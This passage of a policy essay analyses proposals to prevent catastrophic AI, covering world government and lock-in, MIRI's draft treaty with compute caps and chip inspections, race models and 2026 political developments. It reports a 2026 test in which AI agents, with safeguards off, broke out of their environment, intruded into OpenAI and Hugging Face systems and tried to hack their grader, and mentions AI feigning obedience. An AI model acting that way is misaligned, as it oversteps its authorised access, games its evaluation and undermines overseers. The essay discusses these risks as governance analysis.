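Caplan expects world government, if it comes, to develop gradually over centuries. Regional unions like the European Union might grow and merge, or an agency set up to protect the environment might gain increasing power over national economies. Secession currently works against this. Warnings about global dangers would speed the process. Movements that demand great sacrifices to avert a disaster are also the kind that have produced totalitarian governments. In his worst case, exaggerated fears of catastrophe lead to a world government that itself becomes a catastrophe.

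He accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is truly doomed without drastic action. But he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. This is a useful warning about weak arguments for emergency powers, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular danger, such as AI, is exaggerated.

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, no free countries would remain outside it. In his 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom had also suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would stop anyone from keeping such a breakthrough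 to themselves for long enough. He may well be right about ordinary progress, since China was perhaps only six months behind the United States in AI in 2025. But his answer is much less reliable for an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### Published criticisms of Bostrom's paper

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume with Bostrom, argues that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the black balls and leave them alone. Ćirković compares this to consulting a car mechanic, who knows which parts are likely to fail without knowing every detail of the car.

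Bostrom partly anticipates this. He allows that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, and he recommends slowing down dangerous research. He also warns that studying risks can create new ones, and a map of black balls would be very useful to the apocalyptic residual. For AI, a map would add little, since researchers already know roughly where superintelligence lies and several companies are trying to reach it.

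Ćirković also argues that surveillance might create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If tyranny turns people against humanity, growing surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He wants governments to put more effort into limiting totalitarianism and deradicalising its victims.

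A novel is weak evidence for how many people would react this way. Bostrom's calculation also suggests that the effect would be small. If halving the residual removes only 5 to 10% of the risk from type 1 technologies, doubling it should add a similar amount. The same calculation implies that deradicalisation would do little to reduce this risk.

Other critics are more concerned about who would gain power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether security policies meant to protect all of humanity would do so or simply globalise power. *Democratising Risk* warns of "response risk", the danger that existential risk researchers will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. It calls for the field to state its moral assumptions openly and make its judgements more democratic.

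Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, because the measures in the paper become more oppressive only as the threat grows. This fairly describes most of the argument, but Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system before anyone knows what the threat will be. People would then accept some of the risk of tyranny immediately, to guard against a danger that might never come.

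### Would a world state prevent the Singularity?

A secure world state would lack the main motive Vinge gave for continuing to pursue superintelligence, because it would have no rival that could develop it first. If its rulers followed Caplan's rule of avoiding all change, they would have good reason to ban superintelligence, because it would be a very large change.

The rulers of a world government would also have strong reasons to build advanced AI. Universal surveillance would need AI to interpret billions of video feeds, and better AI would catch more plotters and raise fewer false alarms. As Sotala and Yampolskiy note, artificial general intelligence might give overwhelming military, economic and political power to whoever controls it. Rulers might also want it for medical research that could keep them alive, or because they feared that another faction in the government would get it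 first. The most likely policy may therefore be for the state to ban everyone else from developing it while secretly doing so itself.

That project would not have to hurry, which is an advantage over a race. But totalitarian governments are bad at learning about danger. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of the coming German invasion, and that people in such regimes are afraid to pass on bad news because it sounds disloyal. An engineer who suspected that the government's AI was only pretending to be obedient might keep quiet. Yet Stalin's government built nuclear weapons quickly once he made them the overriding priority. A state with both traits could be very good at building superintelligence but fail to notice that it was unsafe. A democratic world government with a free press would be safer in this respect.

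Superintelligence might also come first and lead to the world state. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that superintelligence could discover cheap ways to destroy humanity, and that containing them might require extreme forms of surveillance and global cooperation. They mention the option of preferring a development path that gives somebody enough of an advantage to stabilise the world if necessary. A world state formed this way would come too late to prevent the Singularity and would have superintelligence at its disposal from the start.

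A world state that prevented the Singularity forever might still be a disaster. The forum post *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* lists a repressive global regime and a misguided world government that stops technological progress as separate existential risks. The second could be humane and popular and still deprive humanity of most of its potential.

### How likely lock-in would have to be

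Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. They did not make him fear for his own life, and he wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that nuclear war was the only threat in the volume that gave him pause.

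His figures can still help in comparing the dangers. Let *p* be the chance that technology causes an existential catastrophe without a world state. Suppose that a world state would reduce this to 5%, and let *k* be the chance that the state becomes a permanent tyranny. Humanity's chance of avoiding both disasters under a world state is then 0.95 × (1 − *k*). Ignoring the small chance of permanent tyranny without a world state, creating one improves the odds only if

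*p* > 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *k*).

| Chance of lock-in (*k*) | Chance of avoiding both disasters | A world state helps only if *p* is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 94% | 6% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 86% | 15% |
| 25% | 71% | 29% |
| 50% | 48% | 53% |

If *k* is Caplan's 25%, someone who thinks technology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity's potential should oppose a world state, while someone who puts that chance at 50% should support one. But Caplan's figure covers regimes that last 1,000 years or more, and some of those would eventually fall. If only one in five were permanent, *k* would be 5%, and the person at 20% should support a world state too.

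The 5% left over for technology may also be too low. If the state's own AI project raised it to 15%, the threshold at Caplan's figure would rise from 29% to 36%. Caplan also suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Counting it as twice as bad would raise the threshold at a *k* of 5% from about 10% to 15%.

Only permanent disasters count toward *p*. The death of 15% of humanity would meet the threshold in Bostrom's hypothesis, but it counts toward *p* only to the extent that people might never recover from it. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could therefore still reject a world state on the grounds that lock-in, unlike most devastation, is permanent.

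The comparison also depends on how much power it would take to reduce the danger. Stopping people from building a bomb that could be made at home might require everyone to wear a camera. But as long as building superintelligence takes very large data centres, inspectors could monitor those instead of the whole population. That might achieve much of the reduction in *p* with a far smaller increase in *k*.

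## An international treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty could allow inspections of data centres without a world government. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would stop the advance of general-purpose AI at home and then in all other countries. When the draft was published, campaigners had been calling for restraint for more than two years, and their demand had grown from a six-month pause to a ban with no fixed end.

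### From a pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused.

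Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought its demands were too weak. In *Time* a week later he called for a worldwide moratorium with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every AI chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. His remark about bombing data centres applied to countries outside the agreement as well as to members that cheated. He also thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

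FLI's next text, the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also names as signers former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. The Statement left open who would enforce the ban and how, which is partly why people with so little else in common could all sign it.

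Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had argued for a ban a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* concedes that some governments might not accept the danger and might go ahead with development, so a treaty would need strict monitoring and enforcement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book's case for the treaty is much less developed than its case for the danger. A government would need reasons to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert a catastrophe and that it is needed now.

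An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes into much more practical detail, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise presents the text as one example of such an agreement.

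### Who would join and who would decide

A halt by one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The drafters therefore want the United States and China to start the agreement and bring in nearly every other country.

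An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could admit other members but would act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

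Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because only members could own large collections of AI chips or buy the equipment that makes them. The council's members could also pressure reluctant governments with sanctions. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

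### Limits on training and chips

The rules for a training run would depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, training would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exemption, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

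A lower cap of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Governments can't recall the many models that developers have released for anyone to download, but they could prevent large improvements to them.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 operations, about three times the cap, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models will use no more than 10^26 operations, which is a hundred times the cap. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low number because they don't know where the danger begins. Companies could keep running their existing models, so the public would keep the services it already uses but lose future improvements.

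The agreement would require any linked set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips but have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely.

Each government would register the location, type and quantity of these chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved them. Even broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

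The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the cap and when governments would have to register them. The last column is calculated for a full year of training, using the drafters' assumptions about chip speed.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registration deadline | Operations possible in a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | 3 × 10^27 |
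| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 5 × 10^23 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls about when an unregistered cluster could first break the cap. But the draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its main text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while an appendix allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips. The appendix is more realistic, since the drafters admit that clusters this small are hard to find.

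### Limits on research

Capping compute would not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models under the same cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on training a model across scattered sites, designing better AI chips and improving chip manufacturing. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

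The drafters think governments could enforce this because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people may be critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

One precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. They also cite American export controls on cryptography, but those controls largely failed, so the example counts against their case.

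A bigger problem is that the estimate of 5,000 counts only people. According to OpenAI's figures, its agents already finish many research tasks without help. Agents in a data centre could therefore do a lot of prohibited research with very few human researchers to interview.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. They argue that the danger is greater without an agreement, because an obedient superintelligence would give unrivalled power to whoever built it, who might number between one and ten people. Their system would also be far less intrusive than Bostrom's panopticon, since it would monitor thousands of researchers and the owners of expensive hardware, but almost no one else.

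### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, and the drafters think the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it when researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in aligning AI with its makers' goals and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting it would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

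The drafters concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think leaders should prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some researchers hope to shorten the pause by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, since early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it.

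The draft contains no test for whether the conditions have been met. Because amendments need consensus on the council, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force after the other thought it safe to proceed. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence after withdrawing.

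### What inspectors could verify now

Finding the largest data centres would be fairly easy. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, their heat and their power lines. According to Miotti, the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates using only free satellite images. Inspectors could also visit other big users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they weren't being used as data centres.

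The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For these smaller sites, governments would rely more on sales records, which should be useful because few companies make the hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Investigators could also interview data-centre technicians and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum.

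Inspectors who know where a chip is would still need to find out what it is doing. With 2025 algorithms, chips training a model have to exchange data much faster than chips running a finished one, so inspectors could require connections that are too slow for training but fast enough for running models. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun a sample of the work that operators had declared.

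Controls built into the chips would require fewer inspectors, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and others, which estimated that mechanisms secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to be switched off.

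All this is the assessment of researchers who want a treaty, though they are frank about its weak points. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

That difficulty has probably increased since then. When MIRI's researchers wrote the draft, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. The researchers warned that once AI could do a substantial share of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used finished models, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. OpenAI's figures suggest that AI will soon reach that point, if it hasn't already. A treaty signed today would therefore need the monitoring that the researchers had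 largely hoped to avoid.

### Cheaper training

Suppose models become dangerous once they are as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, developers could build such a model under the 10^24 cap after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). At the more recent estimate of sixfold a year, it would take about 2.6 years.

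The technical body could lower the cap, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If the limit had to shrink threefold each year, it would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

They answer that the research ban would stop most of this progress, and that regular tests of permitted models would reveal the rest. But a long halt could tolerate very little progress. Keeping the same model out of reach for 30 years without lowering the cap would mean limiting improvements in methods to about 17% a year.

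A sudden discovery would be harder to manage than steady improvement. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. If a secret project made a similar discovery, the technical body might not learn of it in time to change the limits. The drafters admit that their agreement would not be robust if somebody found a way to build superintelligence with few chips. A ban would make such discoveries rarer, since most researchers obey the law and companies would have little reason to pay for illegal work, but it could not rule them out.

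### Hidden chips

The drafters cite an estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure is 1,000 chips, about the cluster size at which detection becomes doubtful. In a year, a cluster that size could carry out a training run 30 times larger than the cap.

Scher and colleagues reply that no single method has to find every chip. A secret project would need suppliers, electricians and researchers, any of whom might talk, and governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. The danger from hidden hardware should also be greatest in the first years and then decline, provided that factory monitoring works, because AI chips usually last only a few years and their owners could not easily replace them.

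A country would have to open a suspicious site to inspectors within 24 hours of the council ordering a "challenge inspection", and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council could order one only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

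The drafters expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to check on each other independently, which would help, but an agency that found suspicious activity would still have no guaranteed way to get an inspector inside. This seems a serious flaw in an agreement meant mainly to reassure two rivals, and one that negotiators could fix by copying the chemical weapons rule.

### The temptation to break out

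Both countries would still have their data centres, so either could expel the inspectors and start training again. By the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A country accused of a violation would have five days just to explain itself. Reaching superintelligence would presumably take longer than 12 days, since models already trained at that scale are not superintelligent, but the other country might have only months to respond.

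Scher and colleagues believe the temptation is an illusion, because whoever built superintelligence with present methods would probably die with everyone else. This argument persuades only leaders who also expect that outcome. In Grace's simple game, a government that considers the risk of destruction intermediate does best by copying its rival, so it would keep the agreement only while confident that its rival was keeping it too.

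The drafters also suggest ways to slow a breakout. Limits on annual chip production would prevent a country from building up a surplus, and keeping chips in known places would make them easier to disable. Each country could have a switch to permanently turn off the other's clusters, or the two could keep important hardware in third countries. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would be the most secure option, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters reject this because it would take away the benefits of existing AI. They admit they may not have found the best balance between safety and what governments would accept.

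### Enforcement and war

A dispute would begin with a request for an explanation. If the council decided that a country had violated the agreement, it could require more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its reasons in public, avoid civilian harm where practicable, and stop when the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

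The council's members can veto its formal remedies, including those aimed at themselves, but they do not need its permission to use force. The council reviews a protective action, but the accused country or the attacker could presumably block any verdict. The peaceful procedures might therefore fail in a dispute between the United States and China, when both sides would most need them.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty allows it, so a clear rule makes the threat of force more effective and harder to abuse. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against a common danger. The agreement's advantages over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would be that governments agree in advance on what is forbidden and have inspectors to help them avoid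 false alarms.

These advantages apply mainly among members. A country that had not joined would have promised nothing, and would probably see a strike on its data centres as an act of war. The draft relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and lawyers disagree about how far the article permits a country to strike first.

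The drafters cite Stuxnet, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998 as precedents for protective actions. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. If Russia refused to join, or if China or the United States broke the agreement, enforcement would carry a risk of nuclear war that these attacks did not. A treaty can make such a confrontation less likely by reducing suspicion, but it would not make one less dangerous.

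### Lessons from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The drafters' main model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It offers a similar bargain: countries that give up the weapons and accept inspections can still use the technology for peaceful purposes. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. This is good evidence that rival governments will accept permanent monitoring of a valuable industry.

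The treaty has also failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three have nuclear weapons. Iraq was a member when it began its secret weapons programme, and inspectors learned how far it had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with stronger inspection rules in 1997. North Korea withdrew from the treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop.

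Scher and colleagues have tried to close some of these gaps. Their draft lets members act against countries that never joined, protects whistleblowers, and makes a departing country give up its chips. But North Korea's case suggests that a determined government would refuse to hand anything over, and its neighbours would have to decide whether to fight.

Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs, have built nuclear weapons, or about one country every 14 years. The world has survived these failures, but the drafters think a single superintelligence could destroy it, so their agreement would have to work every time. If countries built superintelligence at that rate despite an AI treaty, the chance of getting through 20 years without one doing so would be about one in four. This comparison is very rough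 because superintelligence may be much harder to build than a bomb whose basic design dates from 1945. Better algorithms could make it easier over time, though, just as gas centrifuges made uranium easier to enrich.

Miotti answers sceptics by pointing out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, yet no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. That record began 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and it shows only that governments have avoided using these weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it.

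### Where governments stood in late 2026

Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The group's article appeared in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement that members would enforce through export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada support binding limits that could include a ban. But Miotti concedes that there is little support in Washington for international cooperation, and that most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously.

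That summer, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI, and the accident brought more attention to the subject. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Two days later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in *Time*, urged governments not to wait for another warning.

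World leaders at the UN General Assembly mostly asked for less than a ban. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident reporting.

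Even FLI did not make a treaty its immediate demand. Its president, Aguirre, urged every country to introduce licensing and legal liability for AI companies, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. These national laws could take effect sooner than a treaty, but each government would again have to worry about countries that did not adopt them.

President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change and said that America was winning the race with China. He also announced that the technology would now officially be called "super intelligence".

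Later the same week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name refers to AI in general. The Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue" in its version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports alongside continuing talks on trade and military matters.

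China described its dialogue with the US as an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This is a different aim from halting AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

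Trump's speech does not quite rule out an agreement of the kind MIRI proposes, since Washington and Beijing would run it themselves, each with a veto. But it would require the United States to give up the lead he boasts of, which the drafters list among its drawbacks. The two governments have so far promised only to exchange views and warn each other about incidents. Scher and colleagues describe six stages on the way to a safe superintelligence. The second includes a direct line between American and Chinese officials, and the third includes negotiations on a cap on training.

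## Slowdowns by companies and national governments

A company or a national government can slow down without a treaty, and in 2026 several tried. All of them had competitors who might not slow down, so their attempts are a fair test of how much restraint is possible during a race.

### How a race trades safety for speed

The standard model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

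Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

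*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. An additional team leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but makes it less likely that any one team's carelessness will matter, so every team takes fewer precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, which means differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions.

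| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's skill, because they can tell when a gamble would be worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it drops precautions. When everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it is less careful when a rival is close behind.

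There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Public knowledge of skills can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. For two teams with *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all skills are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

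Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and agreeing to take more precautions than they otherwise would while racing. The model assumes that everyone understands the danger equally well and that precautions only slow a team down. Real companies may disagree about how serious the danger is and whether precautions also have benefits for them.

### The calls for a slower pace

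Anthropic discussed a temporary, verified pause in June 2026, but most of the industry's public support for slowing down came after the Hugging Face accident that summer. The accident happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents broke out of their test environment and into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

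In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every company should behave as if the accident had been its own. He was especially alarmed that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

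Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing would give companies time to make each model safe without halting training.

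The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. But its only firm commitment was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which did not delay any model. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators lack those supervisors' legal authority, however, so a company can ask them to leave.

Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company is keeping its safety promises without telling competitors how far ahead or behind it is. The race model helps explain why this is an advantage, since publishing how capable each company's models are may encourage rivals to take risks.

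In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position, even if its fears are sincere. This is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would be wrong.

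By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed requiring companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, and to govern the pace of the leading models more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be made safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

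Amodei also disputes the assumption that safety only slows a company down. He describes a "race to the top", in which talented people choose the more careful employer and its competitors then copy whatever attracted them. In the race model, this would mean that precautions slow a team down less. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling *µ*. For five hostile teams that know only their own skill, the risk in the table would fall from 67% to 33%. A 33% chance of disaster would still be terrible, and his evidence for the "race to the top" is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

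### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that companies might need to slow down as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that they set a measurable limit based on perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

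A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its loss is the average of −log(*probability*) for the tokens that actually come next, and its perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

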